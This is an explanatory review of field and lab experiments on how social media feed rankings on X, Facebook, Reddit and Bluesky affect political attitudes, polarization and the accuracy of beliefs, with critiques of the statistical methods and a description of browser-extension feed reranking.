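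No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Persistence is inferred from two groups of people who had sorted themselves by choosing a feed. In a press release on the study, Nature Asia claims more than this design can show when it reports that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed".

The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is probably not due to chance. One result can be statistically significant and another not, without the two being reliably different. Here, though, the estimate for switching off is the more precise one, because that experiment included three times as many people. A rough calculation from the published figures puts its confidence interval at about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a fall of 0.12 SD. If switching off exactly reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero, but they add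 up to 0.14 SD, which is nearly three standard errors from zero.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could still have a cause other than persistence. Chronological users had chosen to change a default setting. They were slightly older than the algorithm users (51.6 years against 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). If people who avoid algorithmic feeds also react strongly to them, while those who accept the default barely notice which feed they are reading, switching on would affect the first group and switching off would not affect the second, even if no effects persisted.

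To test whether differences between the groups explained the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's demographic profile. The asymmetry remained. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that the size of the effect did not depend on this prediction. As the researchers acknowledge, neither check can account for traits that the survey did not record, such as a desire for control.

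The algorithm users may have had the feed on for years, and seven weeks may be too short for their opinions to drift back. If so, the effect would fade slowly rather than last. The table is consistent with both possibilities. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the former chronological users gave answers close to those of long-standing algorithm users, as expected if the feed shifts opinions early and the shift then holds. But these are again two self-selected groups. A better test would take one group of chronological users, switch the algorithm on for half of them, switch it off again, and survey everyone several months later.

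### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Before this study, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms did not affect political attitudes. It came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, who ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two of them, both led by Andrew Guess. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

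The first experiment involved 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020. The researchers gave some of them a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But their affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge and other important attitudes did not change significantly.

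Persistence through followed accounts could reconcile Meta's result with the one from X. The Meta experiment moved existing Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed after the algorithm had already helped to choose their friends, groups and pages, and their attitudes did not change. Switching the algorithm off on X had no effect on attitudes either. No experiment at Meta tested switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

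Results from paying people to leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, since leaving cuts them off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

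Other factors could also explain the difference between the platforms. X is more political than Facebook, and 2023 was not an election year. Meta was also changing its normal feed during the experiment, so the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm throughout. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, some intended to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The results do agree on affective polarization, which did not change on either platform.

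All these experiments, including the study of X, changed the feeds of only some users, so they can't measure how a ranking affects everyone by changing what people choose to post. Milli and colleagues point this out about the Meta study. The Polish and Spanish parties that turned more negative after Facebook's 2018 change would have done so for users in both halves of such an experiment, so comparing the halves would miss the change.

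### When a feature that spreads falsehoods makes people better informed

In Guess's second experiment, which measured accuracy more directly, researchers studied about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group for three months. These users saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan news. Their political attitudes did not change, but they knew less about the news.

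This result is compatible with warnings from Facebook's own staff that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Reshares may contain a higher proportion of false posts than the rest of the feed and still consist mostly of posts from trustworthy sources, which is how Guess explains the result. Removing them took away some false claims and a larger amount of accurate news. A platform that judged the change only by exposure to untrustworthy sources would have counted it as a success. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) adds that the loss of knowledge was clear within the sample, but it is uncertain how far it would extend to all users.

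The experiment may have been able to detect this because knowledge of the news needs constant updating. Accounts that people followed and arguments they remember from last year can sustain an opinion, but can't keep them informed about this week's events. Experiments that remove a feature are therefore better suited to finding effects on news knowledge than on attitudes. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a study in France that had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. They became happier and knew less about politics.

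Less exposure to like-minded sources does not seem to make beliefs more accurate in the short run. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports an experiment that cut exposure to such content by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. It found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims. The participants had long-established accounts and habits.

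Measures of untrustworthy sources also have gaps. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) comments on a newer study that also found no effects. It notes that the study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Those partners published about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Sources they missed counted as trustworthy, so the finding that exposure was rare covers only sources they had already caught.

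### What X has changed since 2023

The 2023 result is harder to apply today because X's ranking system has changed. The code Twitter published that year contained many rules and measurements written by engineers. X has replaced almost all of them with a model based on Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI. When X released the new code in January 2026, it said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

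This makes political bias harder to find by reading the code. Gregor Wiedemann, in the expert opinion for the Science Media Center that Leibniz-HBI republished, argues that older versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. The weights that X released in August 2026 help only partly, because they show how much a predicted reply counts but not whose posts the model expects to get replies.

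According to X's documentation, one of the new system's fifteen predictions is the chance that the user will follow a post's author. If that prediction has a positive weight, the system ranks a post higher when the user is more likely to follow its author. Gauthier and colleagues think these new follows make the effect last after the algorithm is switched off.

The comparison feed has changed too. In November 2025, X began using Grok to rank the "Following" tab as well, and Social Media Today quoted the company as sorting it by "predicted engagement and relevance to you". Users could in principle still choose chronological order from a menu. However, PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the option did not appear on an Android phone, even after updating the app and clearing its cache. A user who opens the "Following" tab today may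 therefore see another algorithmic feed instead of the chronological one offered in 2023.

More changes followed in the autumn of 2026. In October, Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) calls the effect on users' feeds uncertain. Mick, the user who follows X's code releases, reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description of the label, the ranking should ignore predicted replies to these posts. Mick could not confirm that the ranking already did so. Today's algorithm could affect opinion more than it did in 2023, less, or in another direction, and finding out would require a new experiment.

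### Turning the result into a notice

Suppose a platform had to tell its users about this finding. A notice might read:

In summer 2023, researchers studied 1,206 active X users in the United States who had been reading posts in time order. They asked about half, chosen at random, to use the For You feed for seven weeks. Afterwards, about 25% of the For You group called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of the others, though the real gap could be as small as 1 percentage point or as large as 10. The For You group also gave slightly more conservative answers across a wider set of political questions. Among a separate group who already used For You, turning it off for seven weeks made no measurable difference to these opinions. Turning it off does not remove accounts that users have started to follow. The researchers did not test whether people's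 beliefs became more or less accurate. X has changed the feed since then, so its effect today may differ.

The notice begins with the population because the figure does not apply to everyone. The 1,206 people had chosen a feed that most users did not, and they used X often. Gauthier and colleagues expect a smaller effect for irregular users. The comparison comes next because readers cannot tell from "For You makes people more conservative" what those people would otherwise have been reading. The notice gives the effect size as a number of people in a hundred because few readers can picture 0.12 SD.

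Because the survey contained several questions, whoever writes the notice can make the effect look bigger or smaller by choosing which one to report. The question about Zelensky would have given a gap of more than seven in 100. The combined index avoids this problem but is harder to explain. A regulator could require the platform to name the headline question before anyone sees the results, as researchers do when they register an experiment in advance.

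The notice's sentence about turning the feed off needs the most care. It would be false to say that the effects are permanent. Telling users "you can turn it off at any time" would be true, but it would suggest that turning the feed off undoes the effect. The notice therefore reports what happened to people who turned it off, and makes clear that they were different people from those whose feed was turned on.

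### What an average cannot tell one user

The experiment can't show whether the feed changed any one person's mind, though readers of this notice will probably want to know whether it changed theirs. Each participant used only one of the two feeds, so nobody knows what the same person would have thought after using the other.

A rise from 20 in 100 people holding a view to 25 doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Five people may have adopted the view while nobody abandoned it, or fifteen may have adopted it while ten others, annoyed by what they read, gave it up. Of the 25 people who hold the view after seven weeks, five owe it to the feed in the first case and fifteen in the second. A user who is one of the 25 can't tell which case is true, or whether they hold the view because of the feed. Introspection is little help, since someone persuaded by a post usually remembers a reason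 and not the ranking that put the post in their feed.

Results for smaller groups would narrow this down a little. For example, a Democrat could learn that Democrats as a group hardly changed, but that result would still be an average, and it would be less certain than the overall one.

To train a model that predicts follows, X needs records of which posts led people to follow their authors. It could use these records to show each user which accounts they followed after discovering them in the "For you" feed, and how much of their chronological feed now comes from those accounts. This would not prove that the user's opinions had changed, but it would describe that user rather than an average.

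Such a list would also make an off switch more useful. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Switching to that feed changes how future posts are chosen, but the user still follows the accounts the algorithm helped them find. Removing those accounts automatically would be a poor solution, because users chose to follow them and may be glad they did. A list lets users decide which accounts to keep, although it can't undo beliefs they have already formed from what they read. On Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed also showed people more untrustworthy content, so a user who switches the algorithm off to protect their beliefs may lose some of its filtering while still being influenced by its past recommendations.

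## Ranking posts by whether they make beliefs more accurate

Most field experiments on Facebook and X measured attitudes, which have no correct answer. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) measured accuracy by asking people to forecast events whose outcomes would be known within weeks. They built a small artificial feed and compared five rules for filling it, including one designed to make beliefs more accurate. A longer version of the paper appeared in 2026 under the same title.

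### How the experiment filled its feeds

The experiment covered six topics. Three were forecasts: whether the S&P 500 share index would close lower on 31 July 2023 than six months earlier (it did not), whether that July would be the hottest on record (it was), and whether Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month (it was not). The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.

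For each topic, the researchers paraphrased twelve arguments from X, Facebook, Reddit and the debating site Kialo, six on each side. They then recruited 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, who gave each of the 72 posts an upvote, a downvote or a pass. An upvote meant the person agreed with the post, thought more people should see it, or both. People had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that supported their existing beliefs and a 24% chance of upvoting one that opposed them. Posts with a more toxic tone drew more votes overall.

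In the second stage, 1,000 other people stated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read and voted on three posts about it, and stated their belief again. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five rules:

- **Random:** three of the twelve posts, drawn afresh for each reader.
- **Non-personalised engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- **Personalised engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
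- **Bridging:** the three posts with the most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes.
- **Intelligence:** the three posts with the highest sum of upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side.

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. X already uses this idea to select its Community Notes. Intelligence-based ranking favours posts that are likely to make a group's judgments more accurate. The version described here is designed to find arguments that one side values and the other has ignored, and so to show people what Burton and colleagues call "inconvenient facts".

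An invented example shows how far the rules can differ. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives have voted on four posts, and the next reader is a liberal:

| Post | Liberals: up / down / pass | Conservatives: up / down / pass | Rule that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 / 10 / 20 | 15 / 65 / 20 | Personalised engagement (70 liberal upvotes) |
| B | 20 / 30 / 50 | 60 / 10 / 30 | Intelligence (60 + 50 = 110) |
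| C | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 20 / 50 | Bridging (equal upvotes) |
| D | 45 / 50 / 5 | 40 / 55 / 5 | Non-personalised engagement (190 votes) |

For a conservative reader, the intelligence rule would put post A first, because liberals like it most and some conservatives passed on it. The bridging rule would still choose C, and would do so even if only three people on each side had upvoted it, because it ranks posts by the balance of approval, regardless of the amount.

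### Measuring consensus and error

About 200 people read posts under each rule. From each of these pools, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 100 and calculated how much each group's beliefs had changed. On the opinion topics they measured consensus, using the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's beliefs from the group's mean:

ΔVar = Var(revised beliefs) − Var(initial beliefs)

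On the forecasts they measured two kinds of error. T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The change in collective error is

ΔCE = (T − mean revised belief)² − (T − mean initial belief)²

and the change in individual error is

ΔIE = mean of (revised belief − T)² − mean of (initial belief − T)²

In all three formulas, a negative number is an improvement, meaning more consensus or less error. If the event happens and the group's mean belief rises from 40 to 50, the collective error falls from (100 − 40)² = 3,600 to (100 − 50)² = 2,500, so ΔCE is −1,100. Squaring the error also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening minimizes their expected squared error by answering 70 rather than rounding up to 100.

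A group's average individual error always equals its collective error plus its variance, so

ΔIE = ΔCE + ΔVar

This is why consensus and accuracy can move in different directions. Take a group of two people who give an event that later happens chances of 20 and 60:

| Beliefs | Mean | Variance | Collective error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 (before reading) | 40 | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
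| 40 and 40 | 40 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 30 and 30 | 30 | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 20 and 80 | 50 | 900 | 2,500 | 3,400 |

If both people move to 40, they agree completely and their average individual error falls, although the group has learned nothing about the event. If both move to 30, they agree completely but are less accurate than before. If one stays at 20 and the other moves to 80, they disagree more than before, but both individual and group error fall.

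Burton and colleagues borrow the term "positive dissensus" for a group whose members disagree but whose average belief is accurate. Their example is a society trying to predict whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. Agreement has no value in itself here, because the sea will either rise that far or not. No such outcome can prove people wrong about whether public bathrooms should be gender neutral, so more agreement may be a reasonable aim on that question.

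### Which rules did better

The researchers reported their results as probabilities of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen group under one rule improves more than a randomly chosen group under another. A value of 50% means no difference. They calculated it for each topic and averaged over the three topics of each kind. For the forecasts, intelligence-based ranking compared with the other rules as follows:

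| Intelligence-based ranking against | Collective accuracy | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Non-personalised engagement | 17% | 25% |

The ranking method beat three of the four alternatives but did clearly worse than the fourth, which showed everyone the posts with the most votes. Its advantage over showing random posts was larger for individuals than for the group average, possibly because posts from the other side moved people's beliefs closer to each other's as well as closer to the truth.

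Bridging-based ranking, which chooses posts with balanced approval, did worse at its intended task of producing consensus. On the opinion topics, it produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking 65% of the time, but it did better than randomly chosen posts only 35% of the time, non-personalised engagement ranking 38% and intelligence-based ranking 33%.

Burton and colleagues describe both hypotheses as partially supported. They had decided in advance to use that label if a rule scored above 51% against any one of its four rivals, which is a low bar. If all five rules were equally good, a given rule would still pass about four times in five by chance, since it would fail only by coming last.

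The longer version appears to reach the same conclusions. Its abstract still reports only partial support for both alternatives, and repeats that personalised engagement ranking led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other rule. Accounts for the public are less precise. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with "engagement-based ranking", but the 2024 figures show an improvement only over the personalised kind.

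### The feed that people found most insightful

At the end, participants rated how civil, emotional and insightful the posts they had seen were. Those with the personalised engagement feed rated theirs 0.30 to 0.71 SD more insightful than the other groups did, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Yet their beliefs ended up less accurate and more polarised than those of any other group.

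Readers of the non-personalised engagement feed rated its posts the least civil and the most emotional, and less insightful than readers of the bridging and intelligence feeds rated theirs. Yet engagement ranking was the only rule that beat intelligence-based ranking on accuracy. A platform that chose whichever of the five feeds users rated most insightful would have chosen the one that most reduced the accuracy of their forecasts.

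The votes in the first stage suggest why. People mostly upvote what they already believe, so a feed built from their own side's upvotes will tend to agree with them, and people easily find arguments for their own view perceptive. But the readers gave one rating for all six topics, three of which had no correct answer, so someone may have learned something real about the case for religion even if they learned nothing about the stock market.

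Personalisation can also mislead people who have no prior opinion on a subject. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who learned about an unfamiliar subject through an algorithm explored only a small part of the available information. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* adds that they were overconfident in what they had wrongly learned. Readers of the filtered three-post feed were similarly overconfident because the posts always agreed.

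The gap between insight and accuracy is a reason to be cautious about the user surveys that Facebook and other platforms have added to their rankings, though it does not make every survey useless. Facebook's "worth your time" ranking reduced views of misinformation, but that test counted what people saw, while Burton and colleagues measured what people came to believe.

### How much weight the results can bear

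Three forecasts are very few, and under the bridging and non-personalised engagement rules everyone saw the same three posts on a topic, so just nine posts determined each of these rules' accuracy scores. Recruiting more readers would not solve this problem. If each of the five rules had an independent 50% chance of favouring the right side on each forecast, there would be a 49% chance that at least one rule favoured the right side on all three. Chance could easily explain both the success of non-personalised engagement ranking and the advantage of intelligence-based ranking over random posts.

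Scoring beliefs on single events also rewards luck. If the best evidence in June had given Biden a 30% chance of passing 44%, a reader who lowered their estimate from 30% to 10% for no good reason would still have scored as more accurate. Such luck averages out over hundreds of events, but not over three. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where part of the team works, reports that the effects varied strongly by topic and that neither alternative was better in every case.

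The way the researchers drew their groups makes the percentages look more certain than they are. Two groups of 100 drawn from the same 200 people share about half their members. By a rough calculation, the spread between such groups is about equal to the ordinary uncertainty in the average of all 200. A single topic would then need a probability of superiority of about 97.5% to pass a conventional test of statistical significance, and 80% would be weak evidence. The published figures are averages, so some of them may include one topic with a clear result.

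Burton and colleagues also call some of the effects large. Individual accuracy was 1.20 SD higher with intelligence-based ranking than with random posts, but that SD is the spread between group averages. Individual readers vary about fourteen times as much, so for one reader the same advantage is less than 0.1 SD.

Participants read three short posts, had to vote on each, and restated their beliefs immediately, whereas a real user scrolls past most posts and may forget the rest by the next day. Field studies have mostly found weaker effects or none. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% for several months and detected no change in their attitudes. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed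 two large panels of Americans and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month test of alternative feeds, found no effect on news knowledge.

One field test did find that engagement-based ranking made users judge social norms less accurately. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports the eight-week study, which ran on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Engagement-based ranking also showed users more outrage and politics than either a chronological feed or one that diversified how extreme the posts were. A feed may distort beliefs about other people more easily than beliefs about the news, because users have few other ways to find out what strangers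 think.

A fixed stock of 72 posts also can't show how writers adapt to a ranking, which Clementson (2026) stresses in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. If a platform adopted the intelligence rule, campaigners would have a reason to write posts that the other side's supporters would upvote and their own targets wouldn't bother to downvote. Some might do this by writing better arguments, and others by posing as members of the other side.

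### Adding random posts to a personalised feed

Random posts did fairly well in this experiment, at least for consensus, but few people would use a feed of only random posts. A platform could instead mix some into the personalised feed. Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with 163 Americans in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, which a journal has since accepted.

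Each participant joined a live online group session that lasted about an hour. In each of five rounds, they used a seven-point scale to rate a statement about spending money on climate change, and explained their rating. They then read the answers of three other participants and could change their own. Finally, they looked at six people's answers and chose three people to follow in the next round.

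In the "similar" condition, the software recommended people with similar answers, and participants always saw the people they followed. In the "random" condition, it recommended people at random, and participants saw only one of the three people they followed, plus two others chosen at random.

Proma and colleagues define belief rigidity as how unlikely a person is to change position when they see new information. Participants changed their rating 27.4% of the time in the random condition and 22.9% in the similar condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants changed their rating, they tended to move towards the answers they had just read, about equally strongly in both conditions.

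The conditions differed more clearly in whom people followed. In the random condition, the people participants chose were on average 1.55 points away from their own view, compared with 1.20 in the similar condition. University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* quotes Proma as saying that users who see a broader range of perspectives "become more open to differing views". But participants could follow only the people they were offered. In the similar condition, everyone offered was about 1.2 points away, so participants could hardly have chosen anyone distant. In the random condition, the people they passed over were 2.10 points away. These participants preferred people whose views were closer to their own, and they followed a more varied set because they had a more varied choice.

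Proma and colleagues saw a hint in their results that people who see varied views are more aware of being influenced. When asked why they had or had not changed their rating, participants in the similar condition answered "I did not change my mind" 83.9% of the time, though they had kept their rating only 77.1% of the time. In the random condition, the figures were closer, at 75.9% and 72.6%.

None of this is about accuracy, because whether to spend money on the climate is partly a question of values. People can also be too flexible, since changing their minds after every post doesn't make them better informed. The three-post case gives an idea of when randomness would help. If a reader's prior opinion is right 55% of the time and all three posts match it, the reader stays at 55%. Replacing one post with a random one changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. Replacing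 two, as in the random condition, raises the reader's accuracy to 62.4% if the typical post is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 42.4% if the typical post is right only 40% of the time.

Adding a few random posts may therefore do nothing, and adding many helps only on subjects where most of the available posts are right. But real readers do more than count posts, and one surprising argument might lead someone to look further.

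### Ranking for accuracy before anyone knows the answer

In *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Burton explains why platforms often can't rank for accuracy simply by promoting true posts. Many important questions are about the future or about things nobody has measured well, such as how many people have a disease when tests are scarce. No one can mark a single post on such a question as true or false.

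Burton also considers promoting people who have been right before. This works on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where users give numerical probabilities that the site scores, but on most social networks people's predictions are too vague to score. Even a good record may not carry over to a new subject. Burton gives the example of physicists and neuroscientists who predicted Covid case numbers.

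Statisticians can estimate how reliable people are without knowing the correct answers, by looking at how often they agree with each other. If most raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently, those who often agree with the rest are probably more accurate. The method fails when many people make the same mistake, for example by repeating a rumour or out of political loyalty, because it then gives lower reliability estimates to anyone who disagrees with them.

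Intelligence-based ranking is meant to correct for shared mistakes by using the political divide. It needs only votes and a rough idea of each user's politics, and the platform never has to judge whether a claim is true, which partly answers the objection from autonomy. But approval from the other side is not evidence of truth. Suppose liberals give an event a 70% chance, conservatives give it 30%, and it happens. If each side reads the other's favourite posts and moves ten points toward the other, the gap narrows but the average is still 50%. The average improves only if conservatives move further than liberals, that is, if the better-supported arguments are also more persuasive. The method also relies on the relevant division being political, which is doubtful when the question is the level of a share index.

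A more direct approach would be to run the experiment routinely. A platform could choose many questions that will be answered within a few months, show different rankings to small random groups of willing users, and ask for their beliefs before and after. Once the answers were known, it could keep the ranking that had reduced error most. This would take far more than three questions. By the usual statistical standards, a platform would need roughly 150 to 200 to distinguish a ranking that helps on 60% of questions from one that helps on half.

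Such a test would still favour subjects where the answers become known quickly. A ranking that improves forecasts of share prices and opinion polls may not improve beliefs about vaccines, and could make them less accurate. Users might also stop reporting their beliefs honestly if they learned that their responses affected what others saw.

On subjects where reliable reporting exists, a simpler option is for the platform to show users more of it. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a field experiment in March 2024 with 3,395 users of WhatsApp or Instagram in France and Germany. Adding verified news to people's feeds made them better at telling fact from fiction. Together with the Facebook experiment in which people knew less after losing reshared posts, this suggests that supplying good information may improve accuracy more than removing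 bad sources. The platform has to choose which news organisations to trust, but it doesn't have to judge whether each claim is true.

People liked the personalised engagement feed better, so a platform that replaced it with any of these rankings might lose users to a rival that kept it. Lorenz-Spreen says in the Max Planck statement that an algorithm that could improve discussion has little value if users just leave. The experiment by Burton and colleagues doesn't estimate how many users would leave, since its participants had no other feed to go to.

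## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative feeds tested for six months

People may abandon a feed that stops ranking for engagement, and the surest way to find out is to change the feed they already use. Meta's 2020 experiments depended on Meta's cooperation, and the 2023 study of X could only move people between two tabs that X already offered. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what thousands of Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit without the platforms' help. They tested five alternative rankings for several months around the 2024 US presidential election. Three of these had won a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two.

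### Changing a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, X's servers send the browser a batch of posts that they have already ranked. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can catch this batch before it reaches the screen, much as an ad blocker does. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide for other researchers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge it worked like this:

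1. The extension fetches the first batch of posts. On X and Reddit this is 50. On Facebook, which sends posts only in groups of five, it is 10 and then another 35.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server. Advertisements and posts without text keep their places.
3. A program on the server, the ranker, reorders the posts, and in some versions removes or adds some.
4. After a fixed half-second, the server returns the new list and the browser displays it as if it had come from the platform.

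The control group's feeds went through the same system but were returned unchanged. Otherwise, people might have used the altered feeds less just because they loaded more slowly.

The extension receives only the posts the platform sends, so it can easily move a post down but can't promote one that X didn't select. Piccardi and colleagues point out that if a platform selects posts by predicted engagement, a reordered feed still consists of high-engagement posts. Researchers who want other posts have to collect them elsewhere and insert them. The method also doesn't change feeds in phone apps.

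### The five rankers

Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. Both relied on Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Uprank Bridging sorted by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity, which means a reference to shared interests or outlook. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average and subtracted two others:

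score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a blend of scapegoating, moral outrage and us-against-them language. "Toxicity" covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a calm comment scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, while a furious personal story scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The first ranker puts the story first. The second gives the story 0 and the comment 0.35, so it puts the comment first. Both rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places on X.

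The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, which Perspective defines partly as including several points of view. They dropped it because the classifier mostly responded to the length of a comment.

The other three rankers brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that a language model had flagged as ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used posts that contradicted the user's views but came from a source the user would normally agree with. Filters removed outrage bait and conspiracy theories.

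Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The model estimated how an average member of each party would rate a post from 1 to 5, and the post qualified if both estimates were at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against real people's ratings. X's Community Notes, by contrast, uses ratings from actual users.

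Add News inserted posts from 95 news organisations that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker chose stories similar to what the user had recently seen, limited them to 15% of the user's daily posts, and removed nothing from the feed.

None of the five rankers checked whether a claim was true. Add News came closest, by choosing outlets with a good record.

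### Slightly less hostility and a slightly worse experience

The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned a seventh of all recruits to each ranker and two-sevenths to the control group. They surveyed participants at the start, in the week before the November election and shortly before the inauguration in January 2025. The whole project lasted six months, but the two Perspective rankers started on 6 September and the others in early October (21 October on Facebook), so by the last survey people with altered feeds had used them for roughly three to four months.

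The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | News knowledge (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
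| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The pooled fall in affective polarization is small (95% confidence interval about −0.051 to −0.003 SD). On a "feeling thermometer", where people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between their own side and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, a result significant only at the looser 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth, but it is still small relative to the average gap of about 40 degrees.

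The gap seems to have narrowed because people became a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change detectably.

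The experience index combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News is often depressing, and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. The decline does not necessarily count against either ranker, since readers in Burton and colleagues' experiment gave the highest ratings to the feed that left them least accurate.

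### Why more news did not bring more knowledge

The researchers designed the Add News ranker partly to make people better informed. Its estimated effect on knowledge was negative but not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.04 SD, so any benefit is probably small. If scores have a standard deviation of about one headline, a gain of 0.04 SD would mean one extra correct answer for every 25 people.

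Each survey tested knowledge by showing participants recent political headlines, usually five. The researchers had altered some of them to make them false. In January, for example, participants had to judge whether Mike Johnson had been re-elected Speaker of the House (true) and whether Luigi Mangione had pleaded guilty to murder and terrorism charges (false). They could also answer "unsure".

This test is narrow, and its five questions about politics may have missed other things people learned. Add News was also not well suited to it. The headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which many people would have heard about anyway. The ranker matched news to each user's habits, so someone who mostly looked at posts about baseball might have received more baseball news. It had been running on Facebook for barely a week when the November survey began, and the program that collected new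 Facebook posts then stopped working for a time.

Even so, the result weakens the case for adding reliable news as a general remedy. Supplying good information worked in the French and German experiment, but when feeds include only a modest amount of it, people may scroll past without learning anything.

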